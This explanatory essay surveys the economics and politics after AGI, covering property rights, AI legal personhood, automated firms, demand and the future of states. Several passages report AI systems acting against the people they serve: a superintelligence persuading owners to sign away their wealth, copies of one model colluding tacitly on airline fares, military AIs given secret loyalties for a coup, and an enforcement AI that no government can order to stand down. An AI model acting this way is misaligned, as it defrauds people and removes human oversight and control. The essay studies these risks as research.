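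AIs could take what people own. *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong essay, argues that property has always rested on power, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any state. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold when the Spanish conquered them. An AI that formally respected contracts could still persuade people to sign everything away. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit describes how people could also lose their wealth through ordinary trade. New kinds of capital would appear quickly, AIs would know first which ones to buy, and the human share would shrink towards nothing.

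The people in charge of the AI are another threat to existing owners. *On Owning Galaxies* asks whether a chief executive who personally controlled a superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to demand it. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thinks it quite likely that voters would tax away the fortunes of immortal, unemployed plutocrats once the economy no longer needed capitalists. Even a perfectly benevolent AI would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

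In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander also argues that property could survive. He says companies may align a superintelligence as they try to align AI now, by training it to follow a published specification that tells it to serve users and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification in secret would need the alignment team's help and would have to hide the change from colleagues, rivals and the government. In this scenario, policymakers would ask well-behaved AIs for advice, and the existing order would continue, partly because its leaders are rich and partly because "nobody has time to change it".

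Another reader pointed out that in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander had recommended as an illustration, the Oversight Committee seems to replace the shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander answered that the committee's members might be some of the largest shareholders. That would help those members, but other shareholders, such as a retired teacher with an index fund, would depend on the committee wanting the same rules for their shares as for its own.

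### What happened to wealth when regimes changed

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, though he thinks AI may change this. Conquerors seized some of those fortunes. Within twenty years of the Norman invasion of 1066, nearly all the great English landowners had lost their estates, and the Domesday Book recorded the new owners.

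Whether owners keep their wealth after a war can depend heavily on who wins, as it did in Germany after 1945. The Soviet authorities confiscated every estate larger than 100 hectares in their zone without compensation. The Quandt family, whose factories had made arms with forced labour, kept most of its property in the western zones, and its heirs are now the largest shareholders in BMW. In Japan, the government paid landlords for the land it took after the war, but in bonds that inflation soon made almost worthless.

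The owners who kept their wealth were often useful to the new rulers. The Western occupiers wanted German factories running, and the British in India found it cheaper to govern through many of the princes than to replace them. After AGI, owners would contribute nothing except their ownership, so these precedents are weaker evidence that they would keep their wealth.

Families have also recovered from expropriation through work. Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite earn 16% more than other people, although the revolution took their grandparents' land. The families had apparently passed on education and a habit of hard work, and neither would earn much if AGI left the economy with no need for workers.

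Confiscation can do great harm to the people who carry it out. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the example of War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21 that nationalised industry, seized grain and banned private trade. As he told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. A world war and a civil war caused some of this, so the policy's share of the damage is uncertain. But Lenin abandoned the policy in 1921 and let peasants sell their grain again.

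### AI as property, worker or owner

Economists' labels for AI can make it unclear who receives the income. Barnett would count the AGI in a data centre as labour because it does what workers do, while Trammell and Patel would count it as capital because somebody owns it. Under Barnett's definition, labour's share of national income could be 90% even if people earned almost nothing.

Suppose an AI earns $100,000 a year and uses $20,000 of compute. If a company owns the AI, its shareholders get the other $80,000. If the AI owns itself, it pays for the compute and keeps the $80,000, which it can spend or invest.

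Giving AIs property rights would end people's ownership of AIs, a large class of existing property. Assadi compares this to the end of slavery, after which former slaveholders still owned their other possessions. In his proposal, people could still own land, chip factories and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves. Britain paid its slaveholders £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, while the United States paid almost nothing in 1865, although the market value of enslaved people had exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories. Shareholders in AI companies could lose much more if governments followed the American precedent.

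In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Without such rights, they say, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. With these rights, a long series of small, profitable trades would give both sides something to lose. When a reader asked whether such AIs would soon own everything, the reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing something.

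Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues that people could keep their property after AGI even if they were no longer useful. The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property by amending the constitution, and he thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would fear being next. He expects AIs of differing abilities to reason in the same way, because even the best model will eventually become obsolete and will want to keep its savings. Filan objected that the AIs could take property from everyone who produces nothing and leave the rest alone. Assadi replied that an AI that expects to stop being productive one day would not want that rule.

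The reply isn't fully convincing, because property owners often don't see an attack on one group as a threat to all. In the 1530s Henry VIII closed England's monasteries, took their land by Act of Parliament and gave many of the monks pensions. The gentry who bought the land didn't conclude that their own estates were in danger, and output didn't collapse. Assadi argues that a similar American case, the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s, made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But it did little to make white settlers doubt their own titles. AIs might draw the line between themselves and humans just as easily. *On Owning Galaxies* makes the same point when it says that people wouldn't be parties to the AIs' agreements.

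Assadi's argument is strongest if AIs enter the economy gradually and share banks, courts and companies with people for decades, so that they have no separate property system to retreat to. He puts the chance of a sudden, software-driven leap at 5–10%. That estimate seems low, since much recent evidence suggests faster progress than forecasters expected.

Even if AIs respect everyone's property rights, they could come to own most things. They need no food or holidays, so they could save more patiently than any person. Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while people's grows by 20%. After about 57 years, AIs would own half of everything. People would be more than 30,000 times richer than at the start, but they could no longer outbid the AIs for whatever is scarce.

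### Ways to share the income

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders proposals for sharing the gains by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital. At one end, people rely on the generosity of robot owners, which nobody seriously recommends. At the other, each citizen owns some valuable equipment and can shut it down or destroy it with a switch, much as workers can withhold their labour in a strike. The table also lists what each proposal needs to keep working.

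| Proposal | What each person has | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The donors' titles and their custom of giving |
| Basic income | A regular payment and a vote | Tax collection, a means of payment and a government that keeps paying |
| Public wealth fund | Income from shares that the state holds | Company law wherever the fund invests, and a government that pays out |
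| Basic capital | Shares of their own | Share registers, company law and courts |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can turn off | Titles to the equipment, and switches that the AI or the state can't disable |

Trammell and Ho also mention free public services. These would require a state that can provide housing and food, but they could make most cash payments unnecessary.

A public wealth fund can own its shares securely while politicians still decide how much of the income residents receive. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand.

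Giving people shares avoids this problem but creates another, because people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, and a few buyers built fortunes. A ban on sales would prevent that, as critics of tradable claims in *AI 2040* have suggested, but it would also stop families from selling shares to pay for things they needed more.

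Trammell and Ho consider why the state should buy shares for people who could buy their own with a basic income. They suggest that many people would save too little, having grown up in a world where they could always work. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can buy into private companies that reject small investors. Cheap AI advice and pooled savings accounts could address the first and last of these problems, but not the danger from concentrated ownership, because each person who buys a few shares bears the whole cost and gets only a tiny part of the protection.

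### Nayebi's threshold for a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks when profits from AI could pay every American adult a basic income of $12,000 a year without new taxes or new jobs. This would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP. Nayebi concludes that AI must first become five to six times as productive in automated tasks as the automation that preceded it. That would happen around 2028 if AI's capability doubles every year, or around 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

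In the model, machines do a fixed 42% of tasks and can't easily make up for a shortage of human work in the rest. Households save 22% of their income. Operating costs absorb about half of profits, and the government receives 14.5% of what remains, roughly the effective rate of American corporate tax. Raising the government's share to a third lowers the threshold to about three. A monopoly also lowers the threshold, because it makes larger profits to tax.

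The budget behind these results is a simple multiplication:

*payment ÷ GDP = government's share × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP*

With Nayebi's figures, 0.11 = 0.145 × 0.5 × capital's share, so capital's share would have to be 152% of GDP. Capital can't receive more than all of national income, so no improvement in AI could fund the payment on these terms. The equation for output is also faulty, because it makes GDP fall as AI capability rises, for any given amounts of capital and labour. Greater capability enlarges a sum that the equation raises to a negative power. The threshold of five to six and the dates are therefore unreliable.

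The multiplication is still useful without the threshold. If the government took a third of the profits, capital would need to receive 66% of national income to fund the payment, which is high but possible. Growth would make the payment affordable much sooner if it stayed at $12,000. In an economy ten times as large, it would cost 1.1% of GDP, and the government's present 14.5% share of profits would cover it once capital received 15% of national income, less than it receives now. But the payment would by then have fallen far behind average income.

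## Firms

Shares will provide an income after AGI only if companies still exist and still make profits. The word "firm" covers three things that usually go together today:

- an *organisation*, whose members work together by following instructions instead of trading with each other
- a *legal person*, which can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued
- a *claim on profits*, which shareholders hold and can usually sell

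Firms do not need human employees. AI can follow instructions as well as a clerk can. Many legal persons already have no staff. Shipping groups, for example, often register each ship to a separate company that employs nobody. Shareholders need only profits and a record of their ownership.

A firm's organisation, its legal personhood and its ownership by shareholders can easily be separated. One multinational organisation may contain hundreds of legal persons. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still has shareholders after a committee has taken control of its AI's goals. A scenario in which "companies survive" may therefore keep only one of the three.

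### Why organisations exist

The standard explanation of why organisations exist comes from the British economist Ronald Coase. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he asked why so many people spend the day following orders if prices coordinate the economy. A worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager told them to, not because the pay there has risen.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each deal. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what will need doing.

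Giving orders has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows, because managers have more to organise and make more mistakes. A firm therefore takes on tasks until organising one more would cost as much as paying someone else to do it. In a footnote, Coase added that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market. The telephone helped head offices supervise distant branches, but it also helped them deal with outside suppliers, so it could make firms larger or smaller.

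Suppose a furniture company needs 20 tasks done, such as design, delivery and bookkeeping. Organising one task in-house costs $10 a day, a second adds $20, a third adds $30, and so on. Buying any task costs $60 a day in searching, bargaining and checking. The work itself costs the same either way. The company keeps six tasks in-house, since a seventh would cost $70 to organise. The table shows what happens if AI reduces both costs.

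| | Cost of organising each task in-house | Cost of buying any task | Tasks kept in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10, $20, $30… | $60 | 6 |
| Both costs halve | $5, $10, $15… | $30 | 6 |
| Organising gets cheaper faster | $2, $4, $6… | $30 | 15 |
| Buying gets cheaper faster | $5, $10, $15… | $10 | 2 |

AI lowers the cost of coordination in all three cases, but firms may grow, shrink or stay the same size, so their size can't be predicted from a fall in transaction costs alone.

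*Structural Dissolution* (2026) goes further and argues that if one computational system does all the coordinating, the choice between firm and market disappears. In the example, if both costs fell to zero, the company would have no reason to prefer either. But taxes and lawsuits might still give firms reasons to draw boundaries. Coase pointed out that a sales tax applies to trade between firms but not to the same transfer within one, so a government that taxed sales heavily would encourage large firms. Lawsuits encourage groups to split into separate companies. A group that puts its riskiest robots in a separate company can usually protect the rest of its property from claims by people the robots harm, even if one AI runs everything.

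### The fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel expects the costs of organising to fall enormously. His January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies in which AIs do all the work and management, though he was only 25% sure it was roughly right.

Patel mainly argues that companies could copy their best people. Google could run a million AI engineers with the skills of its most gifted one, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role, because a single good decision can be worth billions. A successful company could also copy itself into new industries, which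 is very hard for human companies because their culture and know-how depend on particular people.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also suspect that the limits on firm size are mostly human. People communicate slowly and often dislike work, whereas AIs can exchange information almost instantly and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. In a model Hadfield and Koh describe, as the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one company steadily falls, the economy switches quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in many industries.

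Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, show how AI could favour central ownership. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could profit from it even without the chain. But if headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them better. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient in the model, if the managers are all alike, when

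*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))*

Here *λ* is how many times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, *α* is the share of the value of a manager's uncoordinated effort that she could get alone, *N* is the number of cafés, and *K* is the number that headquarters can keep track of. With 100 cafés and *α* = 0.2, *λ* must be above 2.4 if headquarters can follow only 50 of them, but only above about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100. AI also turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

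Retailing has already moved this way with much simpler software. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third.

There are several objections to the idea that one giant company would take over:

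- *A company needs an outside test.* Patel himself makes this point, which he takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Profits and losses show a company whether its internal plans are any good. A company that bought up all its suppliers and rivals would lose the prices it needs for comparison, much as Mises said a socialist state would.
- *Shareholders would understand even less than they do now.* Patel expects no conflict of interest between the chief executive and the staff, who are copies. But he expects a worse one between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.
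- *Copies need compute.* If a company divides a fixed budget among a hundred copies, each gets a hundredth of it, and the copies also have to spend some of it on communicating.
- *Copies make the same mistakes.* Among 30,000 different managers, someone may notice that a plan is foolish. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying an agent within and between firms produces errors that don't cancel out.
- *Distance causes delay.* Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so machines there must make some decisions themselves.

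These objections are stronger reasons to doubt that there would be a single company than to doubt that there would be ten giant ones. Ten companies could still test each other's plans in the market, and each could run several different models to catch mistakes.

The economy is more likely to end up with a single company if only one company has the best AI. Goldstein (2026), in an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that AI is not a natural monopoly. Training the world's best model is extremely expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap, as DeepSeek showed when it followed OpenAI. This argument is weaker if the economy grows so fast that six months is a long time. If output doubles every year, it grows by 41% in six months, and the leader could use its advantage to buy the chips and power stations that its rivals need.

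Governments could also break up a giant company, which might do less damage than it does today. When a regulator splits a human company, each part keeps only some of the staff, but both halves of an automated company could keep copies of the entire staff. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies on the Effective Altruism Forum, regulators become bolder for roughly this reason.

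### Could firms dissolve into markets?

The cost of buying could fall even faster than the cost of organising. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that AI agents could very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep them. They expect significant changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy, though their analysis excludes superintelligence.

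Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that in fast-changing fields that need little capital, large companies will give way to markets of small, specialised AI agents. A customer would tell a personal AI what they want, and it would use a shared technical standard to hire whichever agents could do the job. Connecting 100 suppliers to one standard takes only 100 links, compared with 4,950 if every supplier needs a separate link to every other.

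Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, which also replaces thousands of links between branches with one link to each branch. The arithmetic shows that a hub is useful, but the hub could be an owner who gives orders or a public standard like the one for email.

The market Klein and Wieczorek predict is therefore stable only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. If most faults arise where two suppliers' work meets, checking soon becomes very expensive, because three suppliers form three pairs but ten form 45. Customers would then prefer one company that takes responsibility for the whole job. They also warn that whoever runs the standard could become a gatekeeper. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds technology for such markets, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

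Easier bargaining also leaves the *hold-up problem* unsolved. Suppose a supplier spends $1 billion on a factory that makes parts for only one robot company. Once the factory exists, the robot company can threaten to stop buying unless the supplier lowers its price. AI negotiators could make such threats in a second, so the supplier would still want either a merger or a long-term contract that a court will enforce. AI might write much better long-term contracts, but they would help only if courts could still enforce them.

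In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AGI to consist of many specialised agents, because running a very general model for every small job is wasteful. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle who would own the agents, and one company could own and direct a thousand of them.

Markets would probably do best where jobs are separate and easy to check, such as translating a manual, and large organisations where many parts have to fit together, such as building a chip factory.

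### How many competitors are there?

Kulveit points out that models of competition assume competitors can be counted. This is harder when AIs can copy themselves, merge and run many instances at once.

In a hypothetical example, two airlines, Alder and Birch, are the only ones that fly a certain route. They have separate shareholders but set their fares with the same AI model, running perhaps as thousands of copies. Each day 100 people want to fly, and each passenger costs the airline $100. If both airlines charge $200, each gets 50 passengers and makes a profit of $5,000. If only Alder cuts its fare to $180, it gets all 100 passengers and makes $8,000, while Birch makes nothing. If both charge $180, each makes $4,000.

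Two independent managers who set fares for a single day would both charge $180 rather than $200, because $180 is better for each whatever the other does. Two copies of one model might each conclude that the other will reason the same way and choose the same fare. Both would then charge $200 without exchanging a message. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices but generally allows them to arrive at the same price independently, so prosecutors might find nothing illegal.

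Hadfield and Koh report that in experiments, separate pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high, and they cite similar evidence from German petrol stations after they adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017. They also suggest that a company selling AI agents could design them to collude with each other, making them more valuable to every buyer. The US Justice Department raised a related problem in 2024 when it sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, and accused it of using the landlords' confidential data.

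Firms run by copies of the same AI model can still compete. A chess program can play against itself, with each side trying to win. But chess players gain nothing by cooperating, whereas two airlines can, so whether the airlines compete depends on the copies' instructions as well as the model. The copies might compete fiercely if each is told to maximise only its own airline's profit and to ignore the fact that its rival is a copy, and if neither can see the other's data. An inspector would need to examine the instructions and training as well as the companies' names.

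Whether Alder and Birch, two airlines that use the same AI model, count as one firm or two depends on the purpose. They are two firms when profits are divided, because Alder's shareholders get none of Birch's profits. They may behave as one when setting fares. They are close to one for safety, since a fault in the model could ground both fleets on the same day. If the developer trains the next version on data from both airlines, they will also share much of their know-how.

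Open markets have the opposite problem, because one participant can look like many. Shahidi and colleagues discuss attacks in which someone creates many false identities. An auction with 100 AI bidders may in effect have only one if the same person owns them all. Companies have to register with a state before they can sue in its courts, but Hadfield and Koh point out that no comparable system exists for AI agents. Registration would at least let a regulator count the agents' owners, even when counting separate minds isn't useful.

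### Who buys the output?

Companies also need customers, and most customers today live on wages. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) describes what could happen if those wages disappear. It is written as an investors' memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen by 38%. CitriniResearch presents it as a scenario, not a prediction.

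In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI. Those workers then spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs by buying more AI. Commentators call this "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". According to the memo, machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

Taken literally, Ghost GDP can't last. GDP can be measured as the total that households, businesses, governments and foreigners spend on a country's output, and each dollar they spend becomes somebody's income. Unsold goods count as business investment, but companies soon stop making goods they can't sell. In the scenario, real GDP is falling by mid-2027, so by then the lack of demand does show up in the accounts.

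CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million a year, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and if the company's sales hold up, its owners gain the other $15 million.

Suppose the workers used to spend $27 million of the lost pay. The AI suppliers spend all of their extra income on chips, electricity and buildings, and the owners spend $6 million of theirs. Total spending then falls by only $6 million. If the government taxed the owners $12 million and gave it to the former workers, and both groups kept spending the same proportions of their income, total spending would return to its previous level. The government could also borrow and spend more, or the central bank could cut interest rates to encourage investment.

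The spiral in the scenario is therefore possible, but only if owners save much more than businesses want to invest and governments react too slowly. CitriniResearch describes a Congress that argues while tax receipts fall, which is believable for a year or two but is a poor reason to expect a permanent shortage of buyers. The largest cloud companies in the scenario are also still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, which adds to demand.

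An economy with enough total spending could still be bad for most people. Car makers need customers, but those customers don't have to be the workers who used to build the cars. If owners and governments do the buying, companies will make what those buyers want, which might be data centres, weapons and spacecraft.

Consumers may not have to be people. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) describes a future in which AIs earn cryptocurrency for their work and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. If a company owns the AI, national accounts would normally treat these purchases as business costs. Kulveit thinks that if AIs own capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption.

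An AI that owns itself might buy more compute so that it can do more paid work, which looks like a business cost. It might also rent a telescope because it is curious about distant galaxies, which looks much more like a person's spending on a hobby. Statisticians would have to decide which of these purchases to count in GDP, and their decision could change the measured total enormously.

After AGI, GDP would become a poor guide to how well people live. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell which ones. These machines take over until the whole economy consists of AI making AI. Companies still have plenty of customers, but people consume nothing.

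### Companies without people

Company law already allows a firm to have no human workers and, in some cases, no human owners, but it usually requires human directors. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be human, while Britain requires at least one human director.

Companies without human owners already exist. The German optics company Carl Zeiss belongs entirely to a foundation, which itself has no owners. People still run both, but no person or family is entitled to the profits. If an AI managed the company well, the foundation could keep collecting dividends indefinitely and spending them on whatever its charter allowed.

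The American limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible because it doesn't need a board, and its manager can be another company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could write an agreement that binds an LLC to follow a computer program's decisions, and then resign. Under the model law that many states have adopted, an LLC without any members must close after 90 days. Two LLCs that owned each other could avoid this rule because each would still have a member, though a court might refuse to accept the arrangement.

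An AI can't own a company because it isn't a legal person and so can't hold shares. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny legal personhood to AI. Hadfield and Koh note that if the law let people sue an AI in its own name, the AI would need assets for a court to seize, or those who won would get nothing.

The requirement for human directors could easily become a formality. In *Looking back from 2041*, nearly every country still requires human boards, but the directors leave much or all of the work to AI. British law requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who approved every AI proposal without reading it might be breaking the law. One who did read the proposals might still have no good reason to reject any of them, if the AI understood the business far better. Even if she did reject one, her refusal would delay the plan by only a day if the shareholders'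 own AIs could vote her out by the next morning and appoint someone who would approve it.

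## States and borders

A company can own robots and enforce its contracts only because some state's courts recognise it. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a *state* as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Others may use force only if the state lets them, as when a security guard restrains a shoplifter.

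A *nation* is a group of people who think of themselves as belonging together, usually because they share a language, a history or a religion. A *nation-state* is a state whose people mostly belong to one nation, such as Japan. The United Kingdom contains several nations, and the Kurds are a nation without a state of their own. A nation can outlast its state because it can exist without an army. Austria, Prussia and Russia finished dividing up Poland in 1795, and there was no independent Polish state for the next 123 years, but people still thought of themselves as Poles. So if a story set in 2060 has French characters, that doesn't show that France still governs itself.

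### What borders do

Borders mark where a state's laws and taxes apply, where it can control who and what comes in, and what territory its armed forces defend. AI labour would affect each of these functions differently.

Farms, power stations and data centres have fixed locations, so people would still need to know which state's courts and tax office are responsible for them. Work done by AI is harder to assign to one country. An AI running in Iceland can draft a contract for a client in Peru without a visa, and Peru has no worker to tax. Peru could still tax the client's purchase, as many countries already do with foreign streaming services.

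Rich countries restrict immigration partly to protect local workers' jobs, and that reason would mostly disappear along with the jobs. A large payment to every citizen, like the one in *AI 2040*, would give these countries a stronger reason to keep people out.

Customs officers might also spend more time on computer chips. In *AI 2027*, China relies partly on smuggled chips, and the American government eventually requires location tracking in all of them. The AI itself is harder to stop, because it is a file of several terabytes that could cross a border in hours over a fast connection. *AI 2040* therefore places the control at the data centres, limiting their connections so tightly that copying the file out would take decades.

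Robot armies would still need places to build, charge and repair their machines, so territory would keep its military value. But a country could hold that territory with very few people.

### Why states might last

A government can send police to the data centres where advanced AI runs, because they are easy to find and hard to move. The largest are the size of small cities and use the output of whole power stations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, most of them in giant data centres and the rest through sales records.

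States can also sign treaties and make companies comply with them. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes *AI 2040*'s call for a deal "between all major world powers". Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. OpenAI and Alibaba could promise each other to slow down, but neither could send inspectors into the other's country without the consent of that country's government.

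Arms control agreements often fail. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. In the comments on thezvi's review of *AI 2040*, a defender of the plan estimates a chance of about 50% that the plan's deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040. A collapse wouldn't necessarily weaken the two states that signed it, though. It would probably restart their arms race, which would give each government more reason to control its AI companies.

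In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused its terms for using the company's AI. Anthropic had signed a contract the previous summer that bound the Pentagon to the company's usage policy, as Scott Alexander explains in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January the Pentagon asked to use the AI for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and against weapons that kill with no human involved, which the Pentagon refused to give.

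American courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court left in force a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic has relied on one part of the state, the courts, to oppose another, the Pentagon.

But the appeals court also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The maker of a military AI might be able to change whom the system attacks after delivery, which a rifle maker can't do. If a government fights with AI it didn't build and can't fully inspect, its monopoly on force is less secure than it appears. Nationalising the company would help only if officials could tell whom the AI really obeys.

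### Armies and taxes without people

The American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers wanted armies to defeat their rivals, and armies cost money. To collect it, rulers needed officials, surveys and courts, which they could then use to govern more closely and raise larger armies. Neighbours who couldn't keep up lost their independence. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

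Large wars also led governments to tax many more people. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did by 1945.

If Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) is right, AGI would remove much of what made large nation-states successful, but not necessarily states themselves. Tilly describes several ways of building a state. Russia's rulers took soldiers and grain from peasants by force. Venice and the Dutch cities had few people but plenty of money, so they borrowed from merchants and hired troops. France and Britain combined money with large populations, and after the French Revolution their mass armies were too strong for small, rich states that relied on hired soldiers.

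With robot armies, a large population would no longer be a military advantage in itself, and money would again matter more than population. Norway has about five and a half million people and a state investment fund worth around $2 trillion. It could buy far more military robots than Pakistan, which has about 250 million people, if someone would sell them. Energy, chip factories and good software would matter too, so the strongest states would not necessarily be small.

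Control of a state could also change hands more easily. *AI 2027* points out that once a robot army is stronger than the human one, power depends on who commands the robots, not on what soldiers are willing to fight for. A president or a company's executives could give the AI secret loyalties and use it to stage a coup that leaves the flag, ministries and borders unchanged. As a safeguard, the scenario suggests that developers could train military AIs to follow the law, or to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

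Governments might have very little time to respond to the changes that follow AGI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the changes of the past century happening in ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the end of the European empires would create 30 new states within a year. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so it would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would either miss most of what happened or let AIs make the decisions for them.

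### One power at the top

A *singleton* is Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can control the most important features of its territory and prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Countries could still exist within it, as Ohio does within the United States.

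In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI project could create a singleton by gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. A lead of a few months could be enough if growth is fast. If two countries follow the same path and one is ahead, then

*leader's output ÷ follower's output* = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A state with a six-month lead has an economy 1.4 times as large as its rival's if output doubles every year, 4 times as large if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. *AI 2027* says a robot economy might eventually double in a few weeks.

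A larger economy isn't enough to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. American output is roughly a thousand times North Korea's, but North Korea can still deter an invasion. The leading country would have to disable its rival's missiles, trick it or persuade it to give in, and it might not want to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use that advantage to conquer the Soviet Union. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the president chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose", although China is already making vague nuclear threats.

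A treaty could also produce a singleton. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their agreement. Both countries replace their old chips with ones that can run only this AI. Once it runs on most chips on both sides, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the machines on its own side. The two governments still have armies, but they have lost their monopoly of force to Consensus-1, which neither can order to stand down.

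Some people want to prevent a singleton of this kind. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even a single democratic superpower wouldn't be safe, because it could become autocratic once nobody needs human workers or soldiers. It suggests building AGI through a multilateral project, or giving democracies outside the United States a larger role in making chips. The second option would let those democracies withhold chips, but it could intensify an arms race.

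### Small states that keep the flag

In *AI 2027*, the Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily" as their influence declines, and Europe's leaders want their own AI effort but lack the ability. In *AI 2040*, according to Astral Codex Ten, no country other than America and China can do much with AI.

Some countries are already independent without having much power. Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands have their own governments, which run schools and courts and vote at the United Nations. But the United States is responsible for their defence and can keep other countries' forces out. They would lose a serious conflict with it, so they are much less independent in foreign affairs than at home.

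Small states sometimes win conflicts with larger powers if they have something those powers need. In 1976 Iceland, which has no army, won a dispute with Britain over fishing rights, partly by threatening to close a NATO base. After AGI, a small country might have a good site for data centres, a rare mineral or a useful vote. The Netherlands is the only source of the machines that make the most advanced chips, but it has followed American wishes in refusing to sell them to China. Its advantage would also shrink if AI helped other countries build the machines.

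### Other ways to organise the world

Scenarios describe several replacements for a world of nation-states. They usually give much more detail about how people would vote or trade than about who would have the weapons.

| Arrangement | Where it appears | What it must assume about force |
|---|---|---|
| Federal world government | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | The centre can defeat any member, including the strongest |
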